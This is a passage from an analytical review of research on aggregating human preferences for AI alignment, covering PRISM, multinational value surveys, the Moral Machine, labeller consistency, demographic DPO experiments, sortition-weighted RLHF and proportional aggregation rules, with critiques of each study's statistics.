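Favourite models also differed by region. Kirk and colleagues ranked the models by how often each beat the others in participants' ratings. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall. A small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of these shifts may be noise, since even random groups of 100 participants produced unstable rankings with no clear leader among the top ten. The sample also covered only a few countries in most regions, so the African result may not apply to the rest of the continent.

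People also raised different subjects. Americans, for example, asked about abortion more often than people from any other region, so a model that handles that subject badly would lose more points with them. But participants who asked nearly the same question still disagreed about the replies. Participants tended to give lower scores to refusals and, to a lesser extent, to reminders that an AI has no personal opinions, but such features of style and format explained only about 6% of the variation in scores.

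Kirk and colleagues then used the ratings to simulate a developer letting a small panel choose one model for everybody. They drew panels of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the representative US sample, took the model each panel rated highest on average, and checked how well that model suited the whole sample. Smaller panels were more likely to pick a worse model. Panels of 100 men also chose worse models for the whole sample than representative panels of the same size did.

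Panels of 100 white people seemed to choose better than representative panels for the US sample as a whole, but worse for people who weren't white. A developer who checked only the average would therefore have preferred the all-white panel. The utilitarian sum has the same problem, because a gain for a large group can outweigh a loss for a small one.

No model pleased everyone. Even the most popular model in the US sample had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite among the models that answered them. With four replies to choose from, a model no better than the others would have a 25% chance.

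PRISM still left out people who don't speak English or don't work on Prolific. Its participants were disproportionately White, Western and educated, and the large British and American samples added to the Western tilt.

### A survey in five countries

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) uses two separate pools of people. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India for a survey. The researchers hired 3,603 annotators in the same countries for Community Alignment, a public dataset for training models.

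| | Survey | Community Alignment dataset |
|---|---|---|
| People | 15,000 | 3,603 |
| Recruitment | YouGov | A data-labelling platform, at $28 to $90 an hour |
| Match to each country's population | Age, gender, education and region, plus race in the US | Age, gender and ethnicity, for a subset of 2,215 people |
| Task | Choose among four replies to each of 20 set prompts | Choose among four replies at each turn of a conversation, often about a subject of the annotator's own |

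The survey covered everyday requests, such as help with writing or travel. Most of its questions used two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel had drawn from a worldwide survey of values. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasize individual freedom. If a user says he is struggling with a loss, for example, a traditional reply might be that his faith can bring him strength, and a secular one might be that healing takes time.

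For each prompt, participants saw a reply from each end of one scale, a balanced reply, and a Llama model's default reply. Zhang and colleagues scored the secular or self-expressive reply as 1, the balanced one as 0.5 and the opposite one as 0, then averaged each person's choices. In every country the scores clustered around the middle, but many people fell clearly on each side of both scales. The differences within countries were large, while the two scales explained little of the difference between countries. A developer who gave each country its own assistant would therefore still have to decide between people who want different things.

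The researchers gave the same prompts to 21 models and had another model, GPT-4o, place the replies on the scales. GPT-4o had matched the researchers' labels 80% to 91% of the time. In English, nearly all the models' scores were on the secular and self-expressive side. The tilt was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models leaned the other way in Hindi.

Zhang and colleagues report that the English replies matched only 41% of human preference scores. This is the share of people who scored at least as high as the models' lowest score on each of the two scales. The other 59% did not necessarily dislike the models' replies. The main analysis excludes every case in which a participant chose the default Llama reply, which is some of the evidence that people were content with what models already say. Each person's score is also an average, so someone who always chose the balanced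 reply would get the same 0.5 as someone who chose a religious reply to half the prompts and a secular one to the rest.

These results show a problem that better recruitment can't fix, because labellers can choose only among the replies they see. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four replies from a model in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets included a traditional reply and 30% included one that expressed survival values. If the developer's starting model gives a frank reply 5% of the time, about 81% of sets of four would contain no frank reply. In those sets, the 3,000 users who want frankness would have to pick the cautious reply they disliked least.

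Asking the model for four replies that "represent diverse values" raised those shares to 60% and 53%. This method also made all four kinds of value much easier for models to learn in training experiments that used an AI judge in place of human labellers. Zhang and colleagues used it to produce replies for Community Alignment. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 of its prompts, so researchers can see how opinion divides on a single question, which they can't do with most earlier datasets because those have one annotator per prompt.

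Neither pool included anyone outside the five countries. The survey offered only Hindi and English in India, which excluded, for example, people who read only Tamil or Bengali. The dataset also missed everyone who doesn't work for labelling platforms.

In 2025, OpenAI compared its Model Spec with the views of more than 1,000 people around the world. It reported that they largely agreed with the document, and it made some changes where they didn't. OpenAI decided which changes to make, so the respondents supplied evidence but had no authority of the kind Coyne describes. A pool of that size also provides little information about any one country. If 1,000 people were split equally among 20 countries, each country would have 50, and even a random sample of 50 has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

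### The Moral Machine

A far larger pool came from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide what a self-driving car should do when it can't avoid killing someone. In one case, the car can either hit a barrier and kill several young passengers or hit two elderly pedestrians on a crossing. Millions of people around the world took part. According to the project's creators, most of those who described themselves were men in their twenties or thirties who had been to college. Because people chose to visit the site, the pool is still subject to the Big Data Paradox despite its size.

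In 2018, Noothigattu and colleagues proposed a way to turn these answers into a rule for cars. They describe each outcome by numerical features, such as how many pedestrians or children survive. Each participant gets a list of weights, called a preference vector, for how much each feature matters to her. To score an outcome, they multiply each feature by its weight and add up the results. They then average everyone's weights, and the car picks the outcome that scores higher under the average.

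Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied what this averaging does to a minority. In their model, everyone in the majority has one preference vector and everyone in the minority has another, and both vectors have length 1. Suppose 70% of people care only about saving pedestrians and 30% care only about saving the young. The average is

$$0.7\,(1, 0) + 0.3\,(0, 1) = (0.7,\ 0.3)$$

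When one outcome is better for pedestrians by an amount $x$ and the other is better for the young by an amount $y$, the groups disagree about which to choose. The average matches the minority's choice only if $0.3y > 0.7x$, or $y$ is more than about 2.33 times $x$. Feffer and colleagues assume that differences between outcomes are equally likely to point in any direction. Disputes then cover a 90° range of directions, and the minority wins in 23.2° of it, because the tangent of 23.2° is 0.3/0.7. The minority therefore wins about 26% of disputes, less than its 30% share of the population.

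The minority does worse if it disagrees more strongly. Suppose it still wants to save the young but would also rather save passengers than pedestrians, so that its vector is (−0.87, 0.5), at an angle of 150° to the majority's. The average is now about (0.44, 0.15), 18.8° from the majority's vector, so the minority wins 18.8/150 of disputes, or about 12.5%.

Whether this is unfair depends on what it is compared with. A separate majority vote on every dispute would give the minority nothing. Random dictatorship, which follows one randomly chosen person, would give it 30% on average. Averaging would match the preference-utilitarian sum if the weights were in a common unit, but the Moral Machine recorded only which outcome people chose.

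Averaging also rewards exaggeration. In the first case, the majority could claim to oppose saving the young and report the vector (0.90, −0.43). The average would then be about (0.63, 0), which gives no weight to saving the young, and the majority would win every dispute. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always cancel out the minority's report in this way. The minority can exaggerate too, and sometimes the two sides never settle on a stable pair of reports, but when they do, the majority always wins every dispute. The proof treats each group as a single player that can choose its weights directly. Millions of separate visitors to a website couldn't easily coordinate like this, so the results for honest answers are probably a better guide to the Moral Machine.

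Feffer and colleagues assume that the pool contains the two groups in their true proportions. Self-selection can leave the minority much worse off. If the 30% who care about the young made up only 10% of the volunteers, they would win about 7% of disputes instead of 26%.

### Non-attitudes and genuine preferences

All these calculations assume that people's answers express their preferences. PRISM itself gives some reason to doubt this, because the qualities people said they valued beforehand were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for choosing a model. Kirk and colleagues suggest that differences between conversations, models or questions might explain the weak relationship. They also point out that people can prefer things that aren't good for them, such as an AI that seems human.

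Ghafouri and colleagues rank labellers' answers by how much each reveals about the person's values. *Non-attitudes*, the answers of people with no view, reveal nothing, and *constructed preferences*, which people form on the spot, reveal a little. Genuine preferences reveal the most, though even these may not be fully settled. Measurement errors, such as a labeller not reading the reply, form a separate group. The political scientist Philip Converse described non-attitudes in 1964, after finding that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart.

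Ghafouri and colleagues checked how consistently people gave ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI were, from 0 to 100. The researchers found nearly identical items that the same person had rated, and called a pair of ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 in PluriHarms.

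They then examined 44 cases in PRISM where someone had given different scores to exactly the same reply from the same model.

| Judgment of the case | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement error | 4 | A reply that merely repeated the user's question scored 47 and 1 |
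| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

The researchers made these judgments themselves, partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about the reply. Because they chose the 44 cases for being inconsistent, the table doesn't show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings. In some cases, the participant may also have had a stable preference and used the slider to compare the replies on the screen. PRISM's participants often rated several replies side by side, so an ordinary greeting might get 100 next to an error message and 50 next to something warmer.

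PluriHarms provides cleaner evidence of how wording affects ratings, because it includes some requests that are rewordings of others. One person gave a score of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a reworded version. Across the three pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues judged equivalent, 17% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points between the two versions, while 71% differed by 15 or less.

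### Filtering inconsistent labellers

Repeated questions would be the obvious way to find unreliable labellers, but Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure for their test of filtering. They sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each person and theme

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of her ratings within the theme}}{\text{average variance of equally large random sets of her ratings}}$$

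A ratio well below 1 means she rates requests on the same theme alike. A ratio near 1 means the theme makes no difference to her ratings, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as a sign of weak or missing preferences.

They then divided people at the median ratio and simulated small panels. For each request, they repeatedly drew five people and recorded whether most of them gave it a harm score above 50. The figure of 18.6% of majority verdicts reversed by filtering apparently comes from this test, though the appendix gives only counts. Drawing panels from only the more consistent half, rather than from everyone, changed the verdict on 17 requests, and drawing from only the less consistent half changed it on 11. Since using either half changed some verdicts, part of the effect probably comes from requests on which opinion was already closely divided.

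The 13.2-point shift that their abstract attributes to filtering is the gap between the two halves. The more consistent half rated requests as more harmful, so if the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent one would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points.

Both results show that the filter changes which opinions the pool contains. The people it removes are more permissive on average, so a company that used it to clean its data would also make its model stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the gap as evidence that inconsistency biases harm ratings downwards, but the gap could equally mean that the filter removes a legitimate point of view.

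The second reading is plausible because the ratio can make people look inconsistent when they are drawing distinctions. Suppose a labeller rates five requests about privacy. She gives 5 to each of the two that ask for public facts about a bank's executives, and 90 to each of the three that ask for schoolchildren's personal records. Her ratings vary a great deal within the theme, although she would give the same answers next week. Someone who rates all five at 80 because they mention personal information would look more consistent. If people who judge case by case find fewer requests harmful overall, the filter will remove permissive people whose preferences are stable.

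A company might not notice that filtering had removed permissive people. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, race, education, politics and other traits hardly predicted a person's ratio, and they conclude that inconsistency isn't confined to particular demographic groups. Filtering is therefore unlikely to remove most of a group such as older people, but the filtered pool could have the same demographic profile as the original while containing fewer permissive people, and weighting by those traits wouldn't restore them. The analysis covered only 97 people, so it could have missed modest differences between groups.

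Filtering by repeated questions would avoid the problem with themes, but it could still remove people whose preferences are mild. Someone who slightly prefers cautious replies may choose a frank one two times in five, and a preference utilitarian would still want to give her preference a small weight. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that partly consistent answers can be useful, and suggest giving them less weight instead of discarding them. They also recommend letting labellers say that they are unsure. They leave open whether filtering or weighting by consistency produces a better reward model.

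People can also waver because they find more than one reply acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge three replies to each of 107 questions, accepting as many as they liked. Three people judged the replies to each question. For 79% of the questions, at least two replies each had the approval of two or more judges. When asked about Malaysia's independence, for example, a person might accept both 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and 1963, when Malaysia was formed. If she had to choose one, she might pick different dates on different days without being careless or lacking a view.

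The 79% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of all the replies they judged, and if each had accepted replies at random at that rate, about 80% of the questions would still have had two or more replies with majority approval. The reasons participants wrote down are better evidence. Chua and colleagues say these show coherent local, practical or cultural points of view behind some of the replies that a single-winner rule would discard. The pool was also very small and partly self-selected, since people registered online before the researchers chose among them for ethnic and age diversity.

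## Experiments that change whose labels a model learns from

To isolate the effect of labellers, researchers have trained the same model several times and changed only the people whose answers it learned from.

### Models trained on one group's ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five replies for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness on five-point scales, which gave 27,375 ratings of 1,761 replies. The prompts concerned gender, and a model without safety filters wrote the replies, so some were unpleasant. For example, when a prompt asked why Australian women were so aggressive and stupid, the model accepted the premise and offered reasons.

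The researchers then used DPO to train a separate model on each group's ratings, comparing women with men, liberals with conservatives, and White with Black participants. They repeated the experiment with seven uncensored open models and pooled the results. Each comparison used the same number of ratings from both groups. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' replies for toxicity, from 0 to 1, and for emotional awareness, as either 0 or 1.

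| Ratings used in training | Quality judged | Pooled difference |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals' minus conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White participants' minus Black participants' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Women's minus men's | Toxicity | −0.035 |

Models trained on liberals' ratings gave about five more replies per 100 that the judge called emotionally aware. All three differences are statistically significant, so changing the labellers was enough to change the models. But the differences are small, and the ethnic comparison used little data. The study's 138 Black participants could have supplied at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness.

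### Values or use of the scale

These groups had rated the original replies differently. Ali and colleagues report that men rated replies as 18% less toxic than women did, but the 18% is a difference in odds, estimated by regression. If 40% of women agreed that a reply was toxic, about 35% of otherwise similar men would. If 40% of liberals agreed that a reply showed emotional awareness, about 46% of conservatives would, and if 40% of White participants agreed, about 49% of Black participants would.

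The groups that gave higher marks for emotional awareness therefore produced models that scored lower on it. These groups may have had different values, or a different idea of what it means to consider someone's feelings. They may also have had a lower threshold for choosing "agree".

If one group simply rates every reply higher than another group does, that shouldn't matter much to DPO, which learns from which of two replies people rated higher. Suppose liberals give a warm reply 4 and a brusque one 2. Conservatives who add a point to everything would give them 5 and 3, still preferring the warm reply. If conservatives instead gave the warm reply 3 and the brusque one 4, their preference would be reversed, which a uniform shift could not explain.

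Generous ratings can still make the data less informative. Where strict raters give two replies 4 and 5, generous raters may give both 5, which hides which reply they prefer. Each participant also rated only five randomly drawn replies, so comparing two replies to the same prompt will usually mean comparing ratings from different people. A poor reply rated by a generous person can then score higher than a good reply rated by a strict one.

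This kind of noise probably doesn't explain the difference in toxicity. Women agreed with one another about toxicity as much as men did, with both groups scoring 0.38 on a measure where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Conservatives agreed with one another slightly less than liberals did (0.33 against 0.39), so noisier labels may account for part of the political difference. All these scores are low, so none of the groups came close to a shared view.

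A better test would have each participant rate several replies to the same prompt. Researchers could then train a model on each person's ranking of those replies and ignore how generous the scores were.

Even then, ratings of particular qualities would not be preferences, because nobody asked these participants which reply they would rather receive. When they rated a reply as emotionally aware, they also rated it as toxic 20.8% of the time. A user who wants a frank assistant might agree that a reply is rude and still choose it, so a developer who trained on toxicity ratings would misread what that user wants.

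The scores also depend on an automated judge, GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with two human experts 85% of the time when they checked 50 replies. If the other 15% of its yes-or-no judgments are wrong at random, they shrink any real difference to 70% of its size, and the measured difference of 0.049 would really be about 0.07. Errors that aren't random could instead exaggerate the difference. If GPT-4o-mini rates emotional awareness more as liberals do than as conservatives do, a model that learned equally well from either group would score higher when trained on liberals' labels.

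Ali and colleagues describe the models trained on liberal, White and female feedback as showing improvements. This assumes that the judge's standard is right for everybody. To learn whether a model trained on conservatives' ratings serves conservatives better than one trained on liberals' ratings, they would have to show conservatives replies from both models and ask which they prefer.

### Handling disagreement

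About three people rated each reply, and their ratings differed for 85% of replies. Ali and colleagues tried five ways of handling these disagreements, using toxicity ratings from the whole pool. The table gives the change in toxicity relative to the same models before training.

| Method | Labels used | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | About three per reply | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | One per reply | −0.229 |
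| Take the majority's rating | One per reply | −0.158 |
| Take one person's rating | One per reply | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous replies | One each for about 15% of replies | −0.039 |

The gap between keeping every rating and taking the majority's is 0.084, more than twice the gap of 0.035 between women's and men's labels. A developer could therefore change a model more by altering how she processes labels than by replacing all her male labellers with women. Collapsing the five-point scale to "agree" or "disagree" also lowered the reduction in toxicity from 0.242 to 0.198. When the researchers trained for low toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO, a newer reinforcement learning method, by only 0.020.

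Ali and colleagues conclude that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives and that more inclusive methods make models safer. The results in the table have a more mundane explanation, which is that with three raters and five possible marks, there is often no majority. If three people give a reply 5, 4 and 1, the tie is broken at random, which is the same as taking one person's rating. That probably explains why the two methods did about equally well.

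Averaging the ratings did almost as well as keeping every one, although it hides who disagreed. It turns ratings of 5, 4 and 1 into a 3, which doesn't show that one person found the reply harmless. The two best methods both use everyone's ratings. The worst method discarded about 1,500 of the 1,761 replies, so its poor result may come mostly from a lack of data.

All five methods learned from the same people, and the judge scored only toxicity. A less toxic model isn't necessarily closer to what those people want, especially if some of them rated blunter replies as harmless. The experiment is good evidence about how to get more information from a pool, but it can't show which method represents the pool best.

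### Training on a panel drawn by lottery

A developer who has to release one model for everybody could try to make her labellers resemble the public. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, did this with American adults as their target population. They used 57,750 comparisons from 1,394 participants in PRISM, a dataset that records who gave each rating.

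They chose a panel using LEXIMIN, a lottery that Flanigan and colleagues published in 2021 for citizens' assemblies. The organisers set quotas, and the algorithm assigns a probability to every panel that meets them, so that the person least likely to be selected has as high a chance as possible. It then raises the second-lowest chance as far as it can without reducing the lowest, and so on.

Suppose the developer has 374 volunteers under 30 and 66 older ones, and wants a panel of 40 with 14 younger members and 26 older ones, to match her users' ages. LEXIMIN gives each younger volunteer a 3.7% chance of selection and each older one a 39% chance. If it favoured some of the younger volunteers, others would fall below 3.7%. With a single quota, these chances are easy to calculate. With several, the same person may count towards more than one hard-to-fill quota, and finding the fairest lottery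 takes an optimisation program. Unlike the lottery for Climate Assembly UK, LEXIMIN doesn't require an estimate of how likely each person was to volunteer. But like weighting by age, it can't correct a skew that the quotas don't capture.

Sana and colleagues set quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, but not for politics. Each group's share of the panel had to be within 10% of its share of the population, so a group that made up 20% of American adults would get between 27 and 31 of the 145 places. They chose 145 because no larger panel could meet all the quotas.

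To get even that many, they let the lottery pick people from any country. Only 56 of the 145 panel members came from PRISM's American participants, and 27 from the British ones. The panel resembled the United States on seven characteristics, but most of its members lived elsewhere. A married Christian graduate in Manchester may have different views from one in Texas. The lottery also couldn't pick anyone who had never joined Prolific, so it didn't fill the gaps in PRISM's coverage.

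The researchers trained one model on the panel's comparisons alone. For another, they kept all 1,394 participants and weighted each by her chance of being picked for a panel. If $L_i$ is the average training error on person $i$'s comparisons, $\pi_i$ her chance of selection and $k$ the size of the panel $S$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in S} L_i\right] = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i} \pi_i L_i$$

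The left side is the error that panel training is meant to reduce, averaged over all the panels the lottery might draw. The right side is the error that weighted training is meant to reduce. For example, if a panel of two must include one older and one younger person, and one older and two younger people volunteer, the older volunteer is always on the panel and each younger one is on it half the time. Over many lotteries, the older person supplies half the panel's influence and each younger person a quarter, which are the same shares the weights give.

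### A constitution from public votes

To test the models, Sana and colleagues used a separate record of what Americans want from an AI system, a list of principles from *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and others, 2024). Constitutional AI is a training method that uses written principles to guide a model's behaviour, and Huang's group asked members of the public to supply those principles.

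According to Sana and colleagues, the project recruited about 1,000 American adults who were broadly representative in age, gender, income and geography. They proposed 1,127 rules on a website and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals. This process produced a constitution of 75 clauses.

This gives the public a different job from most labellers. InstructGPT's contractors applied instructions that OpenAI had written, whereas these participants proposed the rules themselves. But each participant cast only about 38 votes on average, covering about 3% of the statements. If the votes were spread evenly, each statement got about 34. When 60% of the public supports a rule, a random group of 34 people would fail to give it a majority about 15% of the time. Someone also had to decide how to turn the votes into 75 clauses, so the project still depended on an aggregation rule and on the people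 who chose it.

The constitution is a useful test because it came from people outside PRISM. For each clause, Sana and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write 40 questions whose answers could show whether a model followed that clause. They compared five versions of Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-5.2 ranked the five answers to each of the 3,000 questions five times, with the answers in a different order each time.

| Training data | People | Comparisons | Approximate passes through the data | Average score (0 to 4) |
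|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel drawn by lottery | 145 | 5,737 | 20 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's representative US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 12 | 2.12 |
| Everyone, weighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
| Everyone, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.49 |

The score is a Borda count, with four points for each first place and none for last. In direct comparisons, the judge preferred the panel model's answer to the unweighted model's 61.8% of the time and to the weighted model's 52.0% of the time. The ranking was the same with smaller versions of Llama, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, but the weighted model's lead over the unweighted one was narrower, as was the panel model's lead over the model trained on PRISM's US sample.

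### What one panel can show

The panel's advantage over weighting is hard to explain by representativeness, because the equation gives both methods the same target on average. Sana and colleagues drew and trained on only one panel, and another draw might have produced a model that scored lower than the weighted one. Their 95% confidence interval for the panel's win rate, 60.2% to 63.4%, doesn't include this variation between panels, because they calculated it by resampling GPT-5.2's verdicts on the same models.

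The equation doesn't rule out an advantage for panels in general. It implies that the training errors are equal on average, but training is not a simple average, and a model trained on one group's answers can differ from one trained on a blend of many groups' answers. A panel might give a model more consistent preferences to learn from. But that advantage would come from consistency, so a panel very unlike the public might have it too.

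Another possible cause is the number of passes each model made through its data. Sana and colleagues gave every model the same number of updates, so models with smaller datasets went through them many more times. Apart from the two trained on the full dataset, the models in the table rank exactly in order of the number of passes. They started from a base model that had not been trained to hold a conversation, and more repetition may have made some of them better at it.

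The two models trained on less data had changed more, so Sana and colleagues retrained them for fewer steps until the size of the change matched the others. The order of the models stayed the same, which makes the amount of change a less likely explanation. However, the panel model still went through its data about 12 times and the model trained on the US sample about seven times, compared with twice for the model trained on the full dataset.

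Representativeness also doesn't easily explain the comparison with PRISM's own US sample. All 230 members of that sample were American, yet the judge preferred the panel's answers 57.6% of the time, even though Americans were a minority of the panel. Sana and colleagues suggest that LEXIMIN may have helped by protecting members of scarce groups and treating similar people alike. But these are properties of each person's chance of selection, and the weighted model used the same chances, so they can't explain why the panel did so much better than weighting.

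To find out, researchers could draw 20 panels by lottery and another 20 groups of 145 without quotas, then train a model on each for the same number of steps. If the models trained without quotas also beat the full pool by a wide margin, the small dataset would be responsible. If the models trained on the lottery panels did better on average than those trained without quotas, that would be evidence that representativeness helps. Forty training runs are expensive, but researchers could reduce the cost by using the smallest Llama model, where the panel also came first.

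The 52.0% win rate for weighting is better evidence, though of a much smaller effect, because both models learned from the same comparisons, for the same number of steps, and changed by about the same amount. The only other difference was that the weighted version first gave every participant equal total weight, regardless of how many comparisons they had supplied. In the unweighted model, someone with 60 comparisons counted twice as much as someone with 30. Part of the gain may therefore come from reducing the influence of the most active participants, which requires no demographic information.

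The judge's preference for longer answers probably doesn't explain these results. The judge, GPT-5.2, preferred the longer of two answers 53.7% of the time. If only length mattered, the weighted model would have to give the longer answer 77% of the time to win 52.0% of comparisons, and the panel could not reach 61.8% even by always giving the longer answer. A general preference for fluent answers is harder to rule out. A constitution made from public votes is likely to favour principles that most people accept, and a model that writes clear and polite answers will often follow such principles whoever trained it. Clauses on which older and younger people, or religious and secular people, had voted differently would be a better test.

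### Changing the rule instead of the pool

Even with a more representative pool, training can still turn a small majority into near certainty. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) kept the same pool but changed the aggregation rule so that a model would give each reply roughly as often as people rank it first.

Random dictatorship does this exactly, but it requires knowing people's first choices, which comparisons don't always reveal. If half of a population ranks replies in the order frank, balanced, cautious, and the other half ranks them in the reverse order, every comparison is a tie. Swapping "frank" and "balanced" in everyone's ranking leaves every comparison tied, but half the people now put the balanced reply first and nobody puts the frank one first.

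The comparisons do set an upper limit. Everyone who ranks the frank reply first will choose it over any rival. If it wins only 30% of its comparisons with some rival, then at most 30% of people can rank it first. For each reply $y_i$, Kim and colleagues take its worst result against any rival, $u_i$, and make the model give that reply with probability

$$\pi(y_i) = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}$$

Suppose the developer adds a balanced assistant to the two she is considering. The 3,000 users who want frankness all rank it second. Of the other 7,000 users, 2,500 rank it first, ahead of the cautious assistant, and 4,500 rank it second. All 7,000 still rank the frank assistant last.

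| Reply | Ranked first by | Worst result against a rival | How often the model gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 30% | 30% | 23% |
| Balanced | 25% | 55% | 42% |
| Cautious | 45% | 45% | 35% |

RLHF without a penalty for drifting from the starting model would give the balanced reply every time, because it has the highest Borda count. The new rule also favours the balanced reply, as comparisons overstate how many people rank it first. But people who prefer the frank or the cautious reply get their preferred reply about 77% as often as strict proportionality would require.

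No method that uses only comparisons can guarantee every group a very high fraction $\alpha$ of its proportional share in every population. With $M$ possible replies, any two of them could each be the first choice of half the population while every comparison is a tie. The comparisons then don't reveal which two, so to guarantee the fraction $\alpha$, the method must give every reply at least $\alpha/2$ of the time. These shares can't add up to more than 1, so $\alpha$ can't exceed $2/M$, which is two thirds for three replies and a tenth for 20. Real populations can be much easier than this worst case.

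Kim and colleagues tested the rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. They sampled 100,000 comparisons at a time and measured both how often people would prefer the recommended film to one picked at random and what fraction of its proportional share the worst-served group received.

| Method | Preferred to a random film | Share received by the worst-served group |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 78% | 0% |
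| Nash learning | 77% | 0% |
| Proportional rule | 60% | 49% |

The rule gave even the worst-served group about half of its proportional share, but people liked the recommendations less on average. A setting in the method lets a developer choose a point between this result and RLHF's. Raising it makes the model concentrate on the options with the best worst-case results, until it recommends only one film and matches RLHF on both measures.

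The method did less well when used to train a language model. The experiment used ten questions about favourite colours, each with ten possible answers, and simulated the preferences of 1,000 people. Labellers would have preferred the proportional model's answers to those of the untrained model 62% of the time, compared with 86% for DPO. The worst-served group received about 9% of its proportional share, and none under DPO. The task was very simple. With open-ended replies, someone would also have to decide which ones count as the same option, for example by deciding how blunt a reply must be to count as frank.

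The rule also makes lying less useful. A group that makes up a share $w$ of the pool cannot raise its favourite's share above $(1+w)/2$ by misreporting its other preferences, and the limit is often much lower. In the example with three assistants, if the 3,000 users who want frankness falsely ranked the balanced one last, the frank reply's share would rise from 23% to 24%.

Whether proportionality is desirable depends on the developer's goal. It does not tailor replies to individual users, so a user who loves frankness gets frank replies no more often than one who hates them. A preference utilitarian wouldn't recommend it either, except by coincidence, because it depends only on people's first choices, not on how strongly they hold them.

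Proportionality limits the damage from small sampling errors. If a pool splits 51% to 49% between two assistants, replacing a few labellers can reverse the choice RLHF makes, but it changes the shares under the proportional rule by only a few points. A large skew in the pool still produces a large error. Among the developer's 440 volunteers, 68% want frankness, compared with 30% of users. With their labels, RLHF would produce an assistant that is always frank, and the proportional rule would produce one that is frank 68% of the time. If she first weighted the volunteers to correct for their true rates of taking part, the proportional rule would give frank replies 30% of the time.
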